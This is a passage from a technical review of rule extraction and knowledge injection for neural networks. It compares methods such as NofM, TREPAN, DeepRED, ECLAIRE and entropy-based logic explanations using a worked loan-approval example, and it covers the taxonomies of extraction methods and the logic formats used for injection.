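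Starting from the user's needs is sensible, but each recommendation needs a condition. A reason taken from a surrogate is only good for cases where the surrogate agrees with the predictor. The surrogate "approve anyone with a steady income" has a fidelity of 75%, but the bank cannot use it to explain why it refused someone whose only qualification is a steady income, because the surrogate would have approved that person.

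Stan and colleagues themselves say that injection can guarantee a rule only through hard constraints or constraints built into the architecture, which excludes the common methods that only penalise violations during training. The advice also leaves out extraction as a way to get guarantees. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from the network, proved that the tree had the properties they needed, and used it in place of the network.

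In a hybrid system, the record covers only the symbolic steps. If a network reads an applicant's documents and passes "steady income" to a set of rules, the record shows which rule applied, but not why the network classified the income as steady. Stan and colleagues accept that such neural parts may also need to have rules extracted from them.

### Training, extracting, correcting and injecting

Ciatto and colleagues also propose using the two families together in a train-extract-fix-inject loop. A data scientist trains a predictor, extracts rules from it, corrects any that look wrong and injects the corrected rules while retraining the predictor, and can then repeat the loop. The researchers compare this to debugging. A programmer can read a faulty program and change the faulty line, but nobody can do that with a large network, so the data scientist corrects the extracted rules instead.

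They argue for this loop but do not test it. In *Symbolic Knowledge Injection & Extraction for Autonomous Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the same research group, Magnini (2026) calls injection and extraction a "synergistic loop". The thesis reports experiments on injection, for instance with poker hands and DNA, and on extraction for a meal recommender, but no chapter is about the complete loop.

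Parts of the loop are much older. *Generation of Explicit Knowledge from Empirical Data* mentions many papers on "knowledge refinement", in which researchers put existing knowledge into a network, trained and pruned the network, and translated the result back into words. In that sequence, the data do the correcting. More recent work on policies covers other parts:

| Work | How the rules changed after extraction | What happened to the network |
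|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, simplified Pong | People found a fault and added a node to the tree | The tree replaced it |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | A program mirrored rules to cover symmetrical situations | The mirrored rules overrode some of its actions, without retraining |

In the second case, the half-cheetah policy improved in 14% of attempts, by at most 2.9%. This is some evidence that changed rules can improve a network's behaviour, although nobody had corrected the rules and the network itself stayed the same. It is unclear whether anyone has run all four steps and measured the result.

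The simplified Pong experiment also points to the risk of retraining a network to remove a mistake that only its surrogate makes. In this version the paddle faces a wall instead of an opponent, and VIPER's tree of 31 nodes played perfectly in tests. A theorem prover then found that the tree could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and might miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one node and proved that the corrected tree never loses. They did not complete the loop by retraining the original network, which they note did not have this fault.

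Before injecting a correction, one should check that the predictor really makes the mistake, which only requires running it on the relevant inputs. A test of the whole loop would also have to measure what else changes. The hand edit to the loan predictor changed two of sixteen decisions, but retraining a large network could remove the fault and also change decisions that nobody had complained about.

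## How much of the predictor an extraction method reads

The bank can extract rules from the loan predictor by reading its four weights and threshold and working out what they imply, or by running applications through it and looking for a pattern in the decisions. A bank that rents its predictor from another company may have only the second option. Ciatto and colleagues call a method decompositional if it needs to inspect the predictor's internal parameters, even partially, and pedagogical if it can work from the outputs alone. They write that decompositional methods "may be more precise at the expense of generality", and they expect pedagogical methods to work with any kind of predictor but perform worse, because these methods use less information.

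### Searching the weights

The loan predictor approves an application when 4x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 + x4 > 6. The simplest decompositional method looks for sets of inputs whose weights add up to more than 6. The weights for income and savings add up to 8. No weight is negative, so the other two inputs cannot lower the sum, and the rule "approve if income and savings" always holds. The weights for income and an earlier loan add up to only 5, so that pair does not give a rule.

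Four inputs form sixteen sets, including the empty set. Eight pass the threshold, but five of those only add an unnecessary condition to a smaller set that already passes. That leaves three rules: income and savings, income and a guarantor, or savings and a guarantor.

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1991) calls this search SUBSET and describes the exhaustive version as impossible in practice. Each extra input doubles the number of sets of inputs, so a unit with 40 inputs has more than a trillion sets, and a network may have hundreds of units. Taking shortcuts in the search makes the rules less accurate.

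Unlimited computing power would not solve the whole problem, because the list of rules can also become very long. Suppose a unit has 20 equal weights and switches on when at least ten of its inputs are on. Each set of ten inputs then gives a separate rule, for a total of 184,756 rules. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's output was repetitive in this way, and that the repetition often hid a rule of the form "at least N of these M conditions".

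### Grouping equal weights

Their own method, NofM (later papers call it MofN), looks for such rules directly. It treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable, so that only the number of them that are on matters. On the loan predictor it works like this:

1. Group the weights of each unit by size. The three 4s form one group and the 1 forms another.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group. Here nothing changes.
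3. Drop any group that can never change the unit's decision. The earlier loan goes, because adding 1 never takes a sum past 6.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds. The possible sums are now 0, 4, 8 and 12, so 6 still separates them correctly.
5. Write down what is left as a rule: approve if 4 times the number of true conditions among income, savings and guarantor is more than 6.
6. Remove the arithmetic where possible. Two true conditions are enough and one is not, so the rule becomes "at least two of income, savings and guarantor".

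The margin is smaller in Towell and Shavlik's own example, which has seven inputs, three with weights near 6 and four with weights near 1, and a threshold of 10.9. After averaging, the weights are 6.1 and 1.1. One heavy input and all four light ones add up to 10.5, just short of the threshold, so the method drops the light inputs and leaves a 2-of-3 rule over the heavy ones.

Grouping greatly reduces the number of cases to consider. With 40 inputs in two groups of 20, there are 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of counts, compared with more than a trillion sets of inputs without grouping. In the loan example, the number falls from sixteen to eight. Averaging alters the network slightly, which step 4 is meant to repair.

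The method also assumes that every unit is almost fully on or almost fully off, and that training doesn't change what a unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik found that both assumptions hold in networks built by KBANN, which starts from experts' rules. They say that ordinary networks with random starting weights violate them.

Towell and Shavlik tested NofM on two DNA tasks, finding promoters and finding splice junctions. The experts' initial rules classified 50% and 61% of the examples correctly. After they trained the networks on data and extracted new rules, the NofM rules made no more errors on test examples than the networks did, while the SUBSET rules made significantly more. One of the networks had about 3,000 connections, and its extracted rules fit on part of a page.

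These results measure accuracy, but the paper gives no figures for fidelity. In earlier tests, the NofM rules had even been more accurate than the networks. The gap closed when Towell and Shavlik trained the networks in a way that reduced overfitting, where a network learns chance patterns in the training data.

### Choosing what to ask the predictor

A pedagogical method ignores the weights. For the loan predictor it can simply ask about all sixteen applications and fit a tree to the answers, as in the ID3 example. With more features it has to choose which inputs to ask about, and TREPAN, the method behind the promoter trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted, makes that choice while it grows the tree:

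1. Replace the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers.
2. Find the branch of the tree where another question could raise fidelity the most.
3. Invent inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to that branch, and ask the network about them, until at least 1,000 examples are available there.
4. Find the best single yes/no question, then try to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N question.
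5. Close a branch once the network's answers make it at least 95% certain that 95% or more of the inputs there belong to one class.
6. Stop when the tree has 15 questions.

The 1,000, the 95% and the 15 are settings from Craven and Shavlik's experiments. For step 2, TREPAN scores each open branch *n* as

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the branch. A branch that gets a fifth of all inputs and agrees with the network on 70% of them scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. It comes before a branch that is wrong half the time but gets only a tenth of the inputs, which scores 0.05.

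Step 3 gives TREPAN an advantage over ordinary tree learners. Each question in a tree divides the training data, so an ordinary learner has only a handful of examples for choosing the questions near the bottom, while TREPAN can always generate more examples and use the predictor to label them.

The loan predictor illustrates step 4. TREPAN rates questions by gain ratio, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the predictor's decision divided by the uncertainty about the question's own answer. If all sixteen applications are equally likely, "income?" has a gain ratio of 0.19. When TREPAN adds a condition to a question, it can keep the number of conditions that must hold or raise it by one. Adding savings while keeping the number gives "at least one of income and savings", with a gain ratio of 0.38. Then adding the guarantor and raising the number gives "at least two of income, savings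 and guarantor", with a gain ratio of 1, the maximum. The finished tree has one question, while ID3's tree has five.

So the pedagogical method arrives at the same 2-of-3 rule as NofM without seeing a weight. Craven and Shavlik's results on three tasks besides promoters were also good:

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of a C4.5 tree learned from the data | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in the C4.5 tree | Questions in the TREPAN tree |
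|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The numbers of questions are averages over several trees. They make TREPAN's trees look somewhat simpler than they are, because one M-of-N question can list many conditions. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN's trees had 36 conditions in total and C4.5's had 155, but on the voting data the two methods had about the same number.

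Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, doubts that this kind of extraction is worthwhile, because the tree could be trained on the original data instead of on the answers of a network that makes mistakes. The table provides fairly strong evidence against this objection, since the TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all three tasks. M-of-N questions alone don't explain the difference, because ID2-of-3, which also uses them but learns its tree from the data, reached only 74.6% on heart disease. Regardless of accuracy, a tree learned from the data doesn't show how the network decides, which is what an auditor wants to know.

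### What the data leave out

Suppose every past applicant with a steady income also had savings, and nobody without an income had any, so x1 always equals x2 in the bank's files. The predictor approves applicants with both and refuses applicants with neither, because they have at most one of the three things that count. The surrogate "approve if income" therefore has a fidelity of 100% on the files. But it is the same crude rule as earlier, and its fidelity over all sixteen possible applications is 75%.

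A method that only relabels the bank's files has no way of noticing. Compare the loan predictor with another one, which approves when

8x1 + 4x3 + x4 > 6

This second predictor makes the same decision as the first on every past applicant, and the rule "approve if income" describes it exactly. Training on those applicants' files could have produced either predictor. Reading the weights reveals the difference, but so does testing the predictor on one more applicant, who has an income and nothing else. The first predictor gives this applicant a sum of 4 and refuses, while the second gives a sum of 8 and approves.

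TREPAN would query the predictor about applicants with an income and no savings even if the training data contain none, because it generates applicants by drawing each feature's value separately, at its frequency in those data. It may therefore use some of its 15 queries on combinations that never occur, and describe the real applicants less well. Those queries would be wasted in a report on past lending, but the bank would need them if it were about to open in a town where people have incomes but no savings.

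Methods that read the weights, such as SUBSET, avoid the problem entirely because they need no applicants. The best-known decompositional methods for deep networks don't work from the weights, so they lack this advantage.

### Reading a deep network layer by layer

A deep network has several hidden layers between its inputs and its output. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extends an older method for networks with one hidden layer to networks with any number of them. It runs the training examples through the network and records each unit's activation, the number it outputs. It then fits a C4.5 tree that predicts the network's decision from the activations in the last hidden layer.

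Suppose this tree tests whether the activation of unit 2 is above 0.5. DeepRED fits another tree to predict the result of that test from the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer down to the inputs. Finally, it replaces each condition on a hidden unit with the rules that describe it, leaving only conditions on the inputs.

That last step can take a lot of memory and computing time. If a rule has three conditions and ten rules describe each of them, the replacement produces 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules, and the same growth can happen again at the next layer. Of the 141 runs in the experiments, 65 hit the limit of 10,000 megabytes of memory or 24 hours of computing.

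Zilke and colleagues compared DeepRED with a pedagogical baseline, which fits a C4.5 tree to the network's answers on the training examples. The most striking result came from a network they built by hand to tell whether the number of 1s among eight inputs is odd. They gave both methods 150 of the 256 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. The baseline did no better than guessing, while DeepRED's rules were right every time.

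The network solves the task by comparing inputs in pairs, then pairs of pairs. DeepRED therefore needs examples that cover every combination of values within a pair, but not every combination across all eight inputs. For a four-input version, four well-chosen examples out of sixteen can be enough.

This is evidence that the inside of a network can hold useful information, but it is weaker evidence against pedagogical methods. Zilke and colleagues say the baseline would need all 256 inputs to find the right rules, and a method that makes its own queries could have obtained the network's output for the other 106. With forty input variables, no method could query every case, so needing fewer examples would matter much more.

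DeepRED also did better on an artificial task that requires comparing two inputs, which is hard for a decision tree. On a similar task that suits trees, the baseline was much more faithful and used fewer conditions. Zilke and colleagues' only explanation was that the inner structure of that network seemed to interfere with their method.

### A comparison on six tasks

*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a method designed to avoid the explosion of rules. ECLAIRE also records activations and fits rules that predict the network's decision from each hidden layer. But when one of those rules has three conditions, ECLAIRE fits a single set of rules, directly on the inputs, that predicts when all three hold together, instead of describing each condition separately. If ten rules are enough, the result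 is ten rules rather than 1,000. ECLAIRE's running time then grows polynomially with the amount of data, while DeepRED's grows exponentially.

They compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED, with REM-D (an improved relative of DeepRED) and with a pedagogical baseline that fits rules to the network's answers on the training data. Each cell gives the average fidelity, number of rules and running time:

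| Task | Pedagogical baseline | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (two of ten inputs matter) | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s | 88.2%, 3,337 rules, 116 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s |
| Breast cancer, immunohistochemical type | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s | 92.3%, 1,573 rules, 155 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s |
| Breast cancer, histological type | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s | 89.4%, 71 rules, 129 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s |
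| MAGIC (particle physics) | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s | 81.1%, 3,617 rules, 356 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s | 87.3%, 1,183 rules, 2,981 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s |
| Recognising letters | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s | 4.0%, 13,144 rules, 1,577 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s |

The DeepRED version had almost the same fidelity as REM-D throughout. Both methods read the inside of the network but still did worse than the baseline on four of the six tasks. A fidelity of 4% is no better than guessing among 26 letters.

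ECLAIRE is better evidence for the claim that decompositional methods are more precise. It beats the baseline on five tasks, but by more than 2 percentage points only on XOR. On the histological task the margin is 0.1 percentage points, and since 91.3% of the samples belong to one class, a fidelity of 89% means little for any of the methods. For these small gains, ECLAIRE needed two to ten times as many rules as the baseline and took three to 34 times as long. Someone at a hospital who has to read the rules might well prefer 22 rules at 93.0% to 48 at 94.7%.

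XOR is the exception, as it was for DeepRED. The label depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is above one half, so neither input alone helps predict it. A tree learner that splits on one input at a time finds no useful first split, so the baseline returned a single empty rule. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that trees do poorly on this task without a large training set. A pedagogical method can generate one by querying the network, but the baseline had only the roughly 1,000 original examples.

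Neither study included a pedagogical method that generates its own queries to the network, as TREPAN had done twenty years earlier; both compare ways of using a fixed set of examples. In these comparisons, reading the layers helps a lot when the network has learned a combination of inputs that a tree learner would miss, and otherwise helps slightly or does harm.

The older decompositional methods were also unstable. REM-D averaged 3,337 rules on XOR with a standard deviation of 6,281, so two runs on slightly different data could return rule sets of very different sizes. ECLAIRE averaged 87 rules with a standard deviation of 16. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the instability to the multiplication of rules, which magnifies any small change in a tree.

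The claim about generality is better supported. Craven and Shavlik note that TREPAN could extract a tree from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights, although their experiments used only neural networks. ECLAIRE accepts networks of any depth, provided they have hidden layers it can read, and NofM needs a network built from rules. But TREPAN needs a predictor it can run on new inputs, so a bank that has only a file of old decisions cannot use step 3.

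### Proving rules from the weights

*Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun, 1995) describes a method that is hard to place in either category. The method, validity interval analysis, gives every unit a range of possible values and uses the weights to narrow the ranges, forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. If a range becomes empty, the starting assumptions contradict each other.

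A rule can be proved by showing that its opposite leads to a contradiction. For the rule "if income and savings, approve", x1 and x2 are fixed at 1 while x3 and x4 can take any value from 0 to 1, so the sum lies between 8 and 13. A refusal requires a sum of at most 6. No number satisfies both conditions, so the rule is proved for every such applicant without testing any of them. For "if income, approve", the sum can be anything from 4 to 13. Some of those sums would produce a refusal, so the proof fails.

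Thrun's method finds rules by starting from one example and widening it. The first rule covers only an applicant with income and savings and nothing else, (1, 1, 0, 0). The minimum sum stays at 8 when the earlier loan and the guarantor are allowed to vary. Letting savings vary as well lowers the minimum to 4, so that step fails and the method stops at "income and savings".

Thrun tried this on a network that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip, to find out which angles keep the arm from hitting the table. One rule needed only two conditions, upper limits of 90.5 degrees on the second joint and 27.3 degrees on the third, and it covered 17.1% of all possible positions. But the easy regions ran out quickly:

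| Rules extracted | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, the rules became narrow, and Thrun notes that no finite number of them would cover everything. The analysis also treats the layers of a network one at a time, so it can fail to prove a true rule, although any rule it does prove is correct.

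ECLAIRE's rules give an answer for every input but are sometimes wrong about the network, whereas Thrun's are never wrong about the network but give no answer for 15.6% of positions, even after 10,000 rules. A single fidelity score would not show whether a method's failures are wrong answers or missing ones.

### Two questions under one label

Validity interval analysis is decompositional under the definition that Ciatto and colleagues use, because it needs the weights to narrow any range. Yet Zilke and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, and Al Iqbal all call it pedagogical.

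Thrun's method reads a network's weights, but it is sometimes called "pedagogical" because its rules lead straight from inputs to outputs, as TREPAN's do. Most methods that read weights turn each unit into a rule and then combine the rules. Thrun presents the method as an alternative that analyses the network as a whole. The label "pedagogical" therefore sometimes refers to what a method reads and sometimes to what its rules describe. For most methods the two go together, which is probably why the confusion has lasted.

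Andrews and colleagues' 1995 scheme also has a middle category, eclectic, for methods that combine the two approaches. Al Iqbal gives DEDEC, a method by Tickle and colleagues, as an example. DEDEC first analyses the weights to find which inputs the outputs depend on, and then learns rules as a pedagogical method would. Each idle input that the first step finds halves the number of possible cases. On the loan predictor, the first step could discard the earlier loan, and the second would then need to query the predictor about only eight applications instead of sixteen.

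Even with the middle category, researchers still disagree about how to classify some methods. Al Iqbal's method, HERETIC, runs the training data through the network, records each unit's inputs and outputs, and fits a C4.5 tree to each unit. It then substitutes the rules for the lower units into the rules for the higher ones and simplifies the result. Al Iqbal calls this eclectic because it looks at single units but learns their rules from examples. Zilke and colleagues call DeepRED decompositional, although it does nearly the same thing.

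NofM has two labels as well. Ciatto and colleagues and Al Iqbal count it as decompositional, while Zilke and colleagues and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count it as eclectic. Separating the two questions makes the methods easier to compare:

| Method | What it reads | What it first describes with rules | Labels in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NofM | weights | single units | decompositional, eclectic |
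| Validity interval analysis | weights | the whole network | pedagogical |
| DeepRED | activations | conditions on single units | decompositional |
| HERETIC | activations | single units | eclectic |
| DEDEC | weights, then answers | the whole network | eclectic |
| TREPAN | answers | the whole network | pedagogical |

Ciatto and colleagues have no eclectic category. Their phrase "even partially" places every mixed method under decompositional. This is sensible for someone choosing a method, because a method that needs the weights for only one step still can't be used without them.

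Their definition leaves a gap, though. It refers to internal parameters, such as weights and biases, but DeepRED, HERETIC and ECLAIRE fit their rules to activations. Activations are not parameters, because they change with the input, and they are not outputs of the predictor either. Read literally, the definition puts these methods in neither category. Classifying methods by the access they need (outputs only, activations or weights) would close the gap. It would also show that methods that read activations share a weakness with simple pedagogical ones. If x1 equals x2 in all the examples, the trees in DeepRED have no more basis than any other tree for distinguishing income from savings.

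Some methods would still be mixtures. Before running DeepRED, Zilke and colleagues often removed unimportant inputs by ignoring them one at a time and checking whether the network's accuracy dropped. That step needs only the network's answers, and they borrowed it from a method they list as pedagogical. DeepRED could not finish without it on a 784-input network that classifies images of handwritten digits.

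### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, and its hidden units' activations after each item feed into the next step. These activations are the network's state, its memory of the sequence so far. Tickle and colleagues extended the 1995 scheme to recurrent networks in 1998.

Suppose the bank has a second network that reads a borrower's monthly payments, 1 for paid and 0 for missed, and raises a warning after two missed payments in a row. Its state might be an array of 50 numbers. No single number has to represent "missed last month", so describing the units one by one may not reveal the rule. But if we run many payment histories through the network and record the whole array each month, the arrays may fall into three clusters: last payment made, one payment missed, and two or more missed in a row. We can then build a three-state automaton by recording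 which cluster follows each cluster after a 1 or a 0.

This kind of method is called compositional. Unlike TREPAN, it uses the network's internals, but it interprets the hidden units together, whereas NofM interprets them one at a time.

Almost all the methods developed for recurrent networks by 2005 worked this way, so translucency hardly distinguished them. Jacobsson's 2005 review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead sorted them by how they carry out four steps: dividing the possible states into a limited number of groups, running the network to see which group follows which, building the automaton, and reducing it to the smallest equivalent one.

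Those steps reveal differences that the older labels do not capture. If the division is too coarse in the payments example, "last payment made" and "one payment missed" end up in the same group. After a missed payment, that group then has two possible successors, a warning or no warning, and the group alone does not determine which is right. If the division is too fine, the automaton has many states that behave alike, and the last step has to merge them. If the histories never include two missed payments in a row, the third state does not appear, regardless of what the network would have done.

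## Data types for extraction and knowledge formats for injection

The loan predictor takes in four yes/no facts, but most predictors work with less convenient data. Ciatto and colleagues therefore sort extraction methods by the data that the underlying predictor learned from, using six types:

- Binary features have two possible values, such as having a guarantor or not.
- Discrete features have a limited set of values. They are ordinal if the values have an order (credit grades from A to E) and categorical if they don't (types of job).
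- Continuous features can be any number, such as a monthly income.
- Images are grids of pixels.
- Text is a sequence of characters of any length.
- Graphs are points joined by links, such as a map of who guarantees whose loan.

Binary, discrete and continuous features are all tabular data. At most nine of the 132 extraction methods in the 2024 review accept images, text or graphs as input, so at least 93% work on tables. The exceptions all date from 2020 or later and make up about a quarter of the methods from those years.

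Tables suit rules because a column means the same thing in every row. The condition "has savings" refers to the same fact for each applicant, whereas the 300th pixel of a photograph may show a wing in one picture and sky in another. Text and graphs also vary in size, so a given position may not exist in every example.

### Converting one type into another

Ciatto and colleagues point out that binary features are a special case of discrete ones, and discrete features a special case of continuous ones. A method for continuous features can therefore run on binary data unchanged. This works less well for categorical features. If a bank codes jobs as 1 for employed, 2 for self-employed and 3 for retired, the method may produce the condition "job code above 1", which groups self-employed and retired people only because their codes are higher.

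In the other direction, the data need converting. Binning divides a continuous feature into ranges, for example five income bins with boundaries at €1,000, €2,000, €3,000 and €4,000 a month. One-hot encoding then gives each bin its own yes/no input, so an income of €2,500 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Categorical features need only one-hot encoding.

More than 50 methods in the table have both the "continuous" and the "discrete" label. According to Ciatto and colleagues, these include methods designed to convert between the two data types. Whether a method has both labels therefore depends partly on whether the method or its user does the conversion.

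Binning loses precision. Suppose the predictor approves people who earn more than €2,300 and refuses the rest, and one bin covers €2,000 to €3,000. A rule based on the bins must treat everyone in that bin the same way. If a fifth of applicants fall in the bin, with incomes spread evenly, the best such rule is wrong about 30% of them, which limits its fidelity to 94%. Narrower bins reduce the error but add inputs. A tree learner such as C4.5 avoids fixed bins by choosing its thresholds as it grows the tree. Training the predictor itself on binned incomes would also allow perfect fidelity, but only because the predictor would then treat €2,100 and €2,900 as the same income.

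One-hot encoding also creates impossible inputs. Ten continuous features with five bins each become 50 binary inputs. An applicant falls into exactly one bin per feature, so only 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations are valid. The 50 binary inputs have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion, so only about one in 115 million is valid. In the rest, at least one feature, such as income, falls into several bins or none.

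Almost all the queries would therefore describe impossible applicants if a method generated them from random zeros and ones. Setting each input to 1 as often as it is 1 in the data helps, but if every bin holds a fifth of the applicants, still only about one query in 7,500 is valid. The predictor returns outputs for the invalid queries too, although its training data included nothing like them, and the surrogate may end up describing those outputs. Picking one bin for each feature and encoding the result avoids this problem, but the method then needs information about which inputs belong to the same feature.

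Methods that read weights need the same information. SUBSET, which searches for sets of inputs whose weights pass the threshold, could return "approve if income is in the second bin and in the third bin". The weights may well support that rule, but it never applies because an income falls in only one bin.

### Rules about concepts instead of pixels

For images, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) use two networks in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*. The first turns a photograph of a bird into concepts, which are named attributes such as "black wings". The second predicts the species from the concepts. The rules describe only the second network, so they refer to concepts rather than single pixels. Rules about single pixels would also be symbolic, but few people could learn anything from them. For tables, the features serve as concepts, possibly after binning.

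The second network has a special first layer that pushes it to rely on few concepts. For each class, the method works as follows:

1. Add up the sizes of all the weights leaving concept *j*, ignoring their signs, to get a total γ*ⱼ*.
2. Turn the totals into shares that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}}$$

3. Divide every share by the largest one, so that the most important concept scores 1. Multiply each concept's value by its score before passing it on.
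4. During training, penalise the network for spreading the shares over many concepts. The penalty is proportional to their entropy, −Σ α*ⱼ* log α*ⱼ*, which is zero when one concept has the whole share.
5. After training, drop the concepts that score below 0.5, and round the remaining values and the network's output to 0 or 1. List the combinations that occur in the data, with the network's decision for each.
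6. Turn each accepted combination into a rule such as "A and B and not C". Starting with the most common, join the rules with "or" for as long as this improves accuracy on separate examples.

Low values of the temperature setting τ exaggerate the differences between concepts. With the loan predictor's weights of 4, 4, 4 and 1 and a temperature of 1, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.05, so the earlier loan drops out. The network approves four of the eight remaining combinations, which simplify to the same three rules as SUBSET. At a temperature of 5, the earlier loan would score 0.55 and stay in, and the simplification would have to remove it.

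This calculation only illustrates the arithmetic. The bank could not apply the method to a predictor it already has, because the special layer must be present during training. This is why Barbiero and colleagues call their approach explainable by design.

The entropy penalty seems to matter. In a small artificial test, one output depended on whether exactly one of two inputs was on. With a penalty on the size of the weights, a common alternative, an irrelevant third input scored about 0.99. The entropy penalty brought the scores of irrelevant inputs close to zero.

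The main experiments covered two tables and two sets of images. Rule length is the number of conditions:

| Task | Concepts | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Fidelity of the rules | Rule length | Rule length for a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care (table) | 90 | 79.1% | 77.8% | 79.1% | 3.5 | 66.6 |
| Electoral democracy or not (table) | 82 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 90.9% | 3.1 | 30.2 |
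| Odd or even digit (images) | 10 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| Species of bird (images) | 108 | 93.0% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 3.7 | 45.9 |

The special layer barely reduced accuracy, and most of the rules are short. However, the intensive-care rules give a different prediction from their network for about one patient in five. This is probably because three or four conditions are too few to reproduce what the network does with 90 inputs. Rounding the inputs is unlikely to be the cause, since Barbiero and colleagues had already binned and one-hot encoded the continuous measurements. The rules also changed from one training run to the next. They scored 29% on a measure of how often the same concepts reappeared over five runs, compared with 40% for decision trees.

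The fidelity score for birds may overstate how closely the rules match the network. There are 200 species, so if the score counts agreement one species at a time, a rule that never applies would agree with the network about 99.5% of the time. The rules' F1 score is better evidence because it falls with both missed birds and false alarms. It averaged 95.2%, compared with 89.4% for decision trees.

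The odd-digit rule is long because of one-hot encoding. Each image shows exactly one digit, so only ten of the 1,024 combinations of the ten concepts can occur. The rule's length of 50 fits a formula that states, for each of the five odd digits, that the image shows that digit and none of the other nine. Ignoring the 1,014 impossible combinations would shorten the rule to "1, 3, 5, 7 or 9".

### What the "images" label hides

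Ciatto and colleagues list this method under images, although two of its four tasks use tables and none of its rules refers to pixels. The fidelity scores compare the rules only with the second network, so they do not show how the first network recognises black wings or whether it responds to the background instead.

*Logic Explained Networks* (2021) describes the wider family that includes the entropy method. These networks also take in concepts and produce formulas about them, yet the 2024 table puts them under continuous and discrete data. Someone looking for a way to explain an image classifier would find the entropy method but miss the wider family. The two would be grouped together if the table recorded what the rules are about as well as what the predictor takes in. Stan and colleagues come closer to this by including concepts among the symbolic objects in their taxonomy, alongside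 rules, trees, logic and programs, knowledge graphs and fuzzy sets.

Concepts need labels, which can be expensive. The bird photographs came with 312 labelled attributes, but the labels were so noisy that Barbiero and colleagues kept only 108 attributes after cleaning. Many image collections have no such labels. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022) applies the entropy layer to networks that take graphs as input. Its method learns the concepts without needing labels for them, but someone still has to work out what each concept stands for.

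*LogicCBMs* (2025) mentions attempts to use large language models to help choose and label concepts. Its own method builds the logic into the network, so that training adjusts the logical connections directly. Logic Explained Networks instead build their table of combinations after training.

### The languages that injection accepts

Barbiero and colleagues call their formulas first-order logic, because each one begins "for every *x*". Ciatto and colleagues list them as propositional, presumably because every condition is about the same *x*. The difference matters more for injection, where the knowledge often concerns relations between people or things. The 2024 review distinguishes seven formats:

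| Format | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full first-order logic | Variables, "for every", "there is", relations and functions | Every loan has someone who signs for it: ∀x (loan(x) → ∃y signs(y, x)) |
| Horn clauses | If-then rules with a single conclusion; functions allowed | A customer in good standing who pays this month is in good standing next month: good(x, next(m)) ← good(x, m), paid(x, m) |
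| Datalog | Horn clauses without functions | A customer whose guarantor has defaulted is risky: risky(x) ← guarantees(y, x), defaulted(y) |
| Modal logic | Adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) | A default always leads to a review: □(default → ◇review) |
| Knowledge graph | Single facts that link two things | (Anna, guarantees, Ben) |
| Propositional logic | Yes/no statements without variables | No income, no loan: ¬income → refuse |
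| Expert knowledge | Anything an expert can turn into data | A physics formula that generates training examples |

Knowledge graphs are the most common format for injected knowledge. Propositional logic and full first-order logic follow with about twenty methods each, while modal logic has only one or two. Papers rarely state which logic they use, so Ciatto and colleagues inferred it from the restrictions each method imposes.

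The logics are presented in order of decreasing expressiveness, but modal logic has no fixed place in this order because it adds operators to some other logic. More expressive languages make computation harder. A program can always determine whether a set of propositional policies contradicts itself, although this may take a long time. No program can do so for every set of policies written in full first-order logic. A bank that wants to check its policies for contradictions before injecting them therefore has a reason to choose propositional logic.

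Ciatto and colleagues add that the injected knowledge should serve the same purpose as the predictor and use the same information. For a predictor that decides loan applications, the rule "no income, no loan" meets this requirement. Knowledge graphs, the most common format, fit it poorly because they store facts such as "Anna guarantees Ben's loan", which do not decide any application.

### Expanding rules into instances

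An ordinary network has a fixed number of numeric inputs, so it has no obvious place for a variable. Many injection methods therefore replace a rule with all its instances before training, a step called grounding. With three customers, Anna, Ben and Carla, the Datalog rule about risky customers has 3 × 3 = 9 instances. One is "Ben is risky if Anna guarantees his loan and Anna has defaulted", which is propositional because it contains only yes/no statements about named people. The network can then have a unit for each statement, or a training penalty for each instance it violates.

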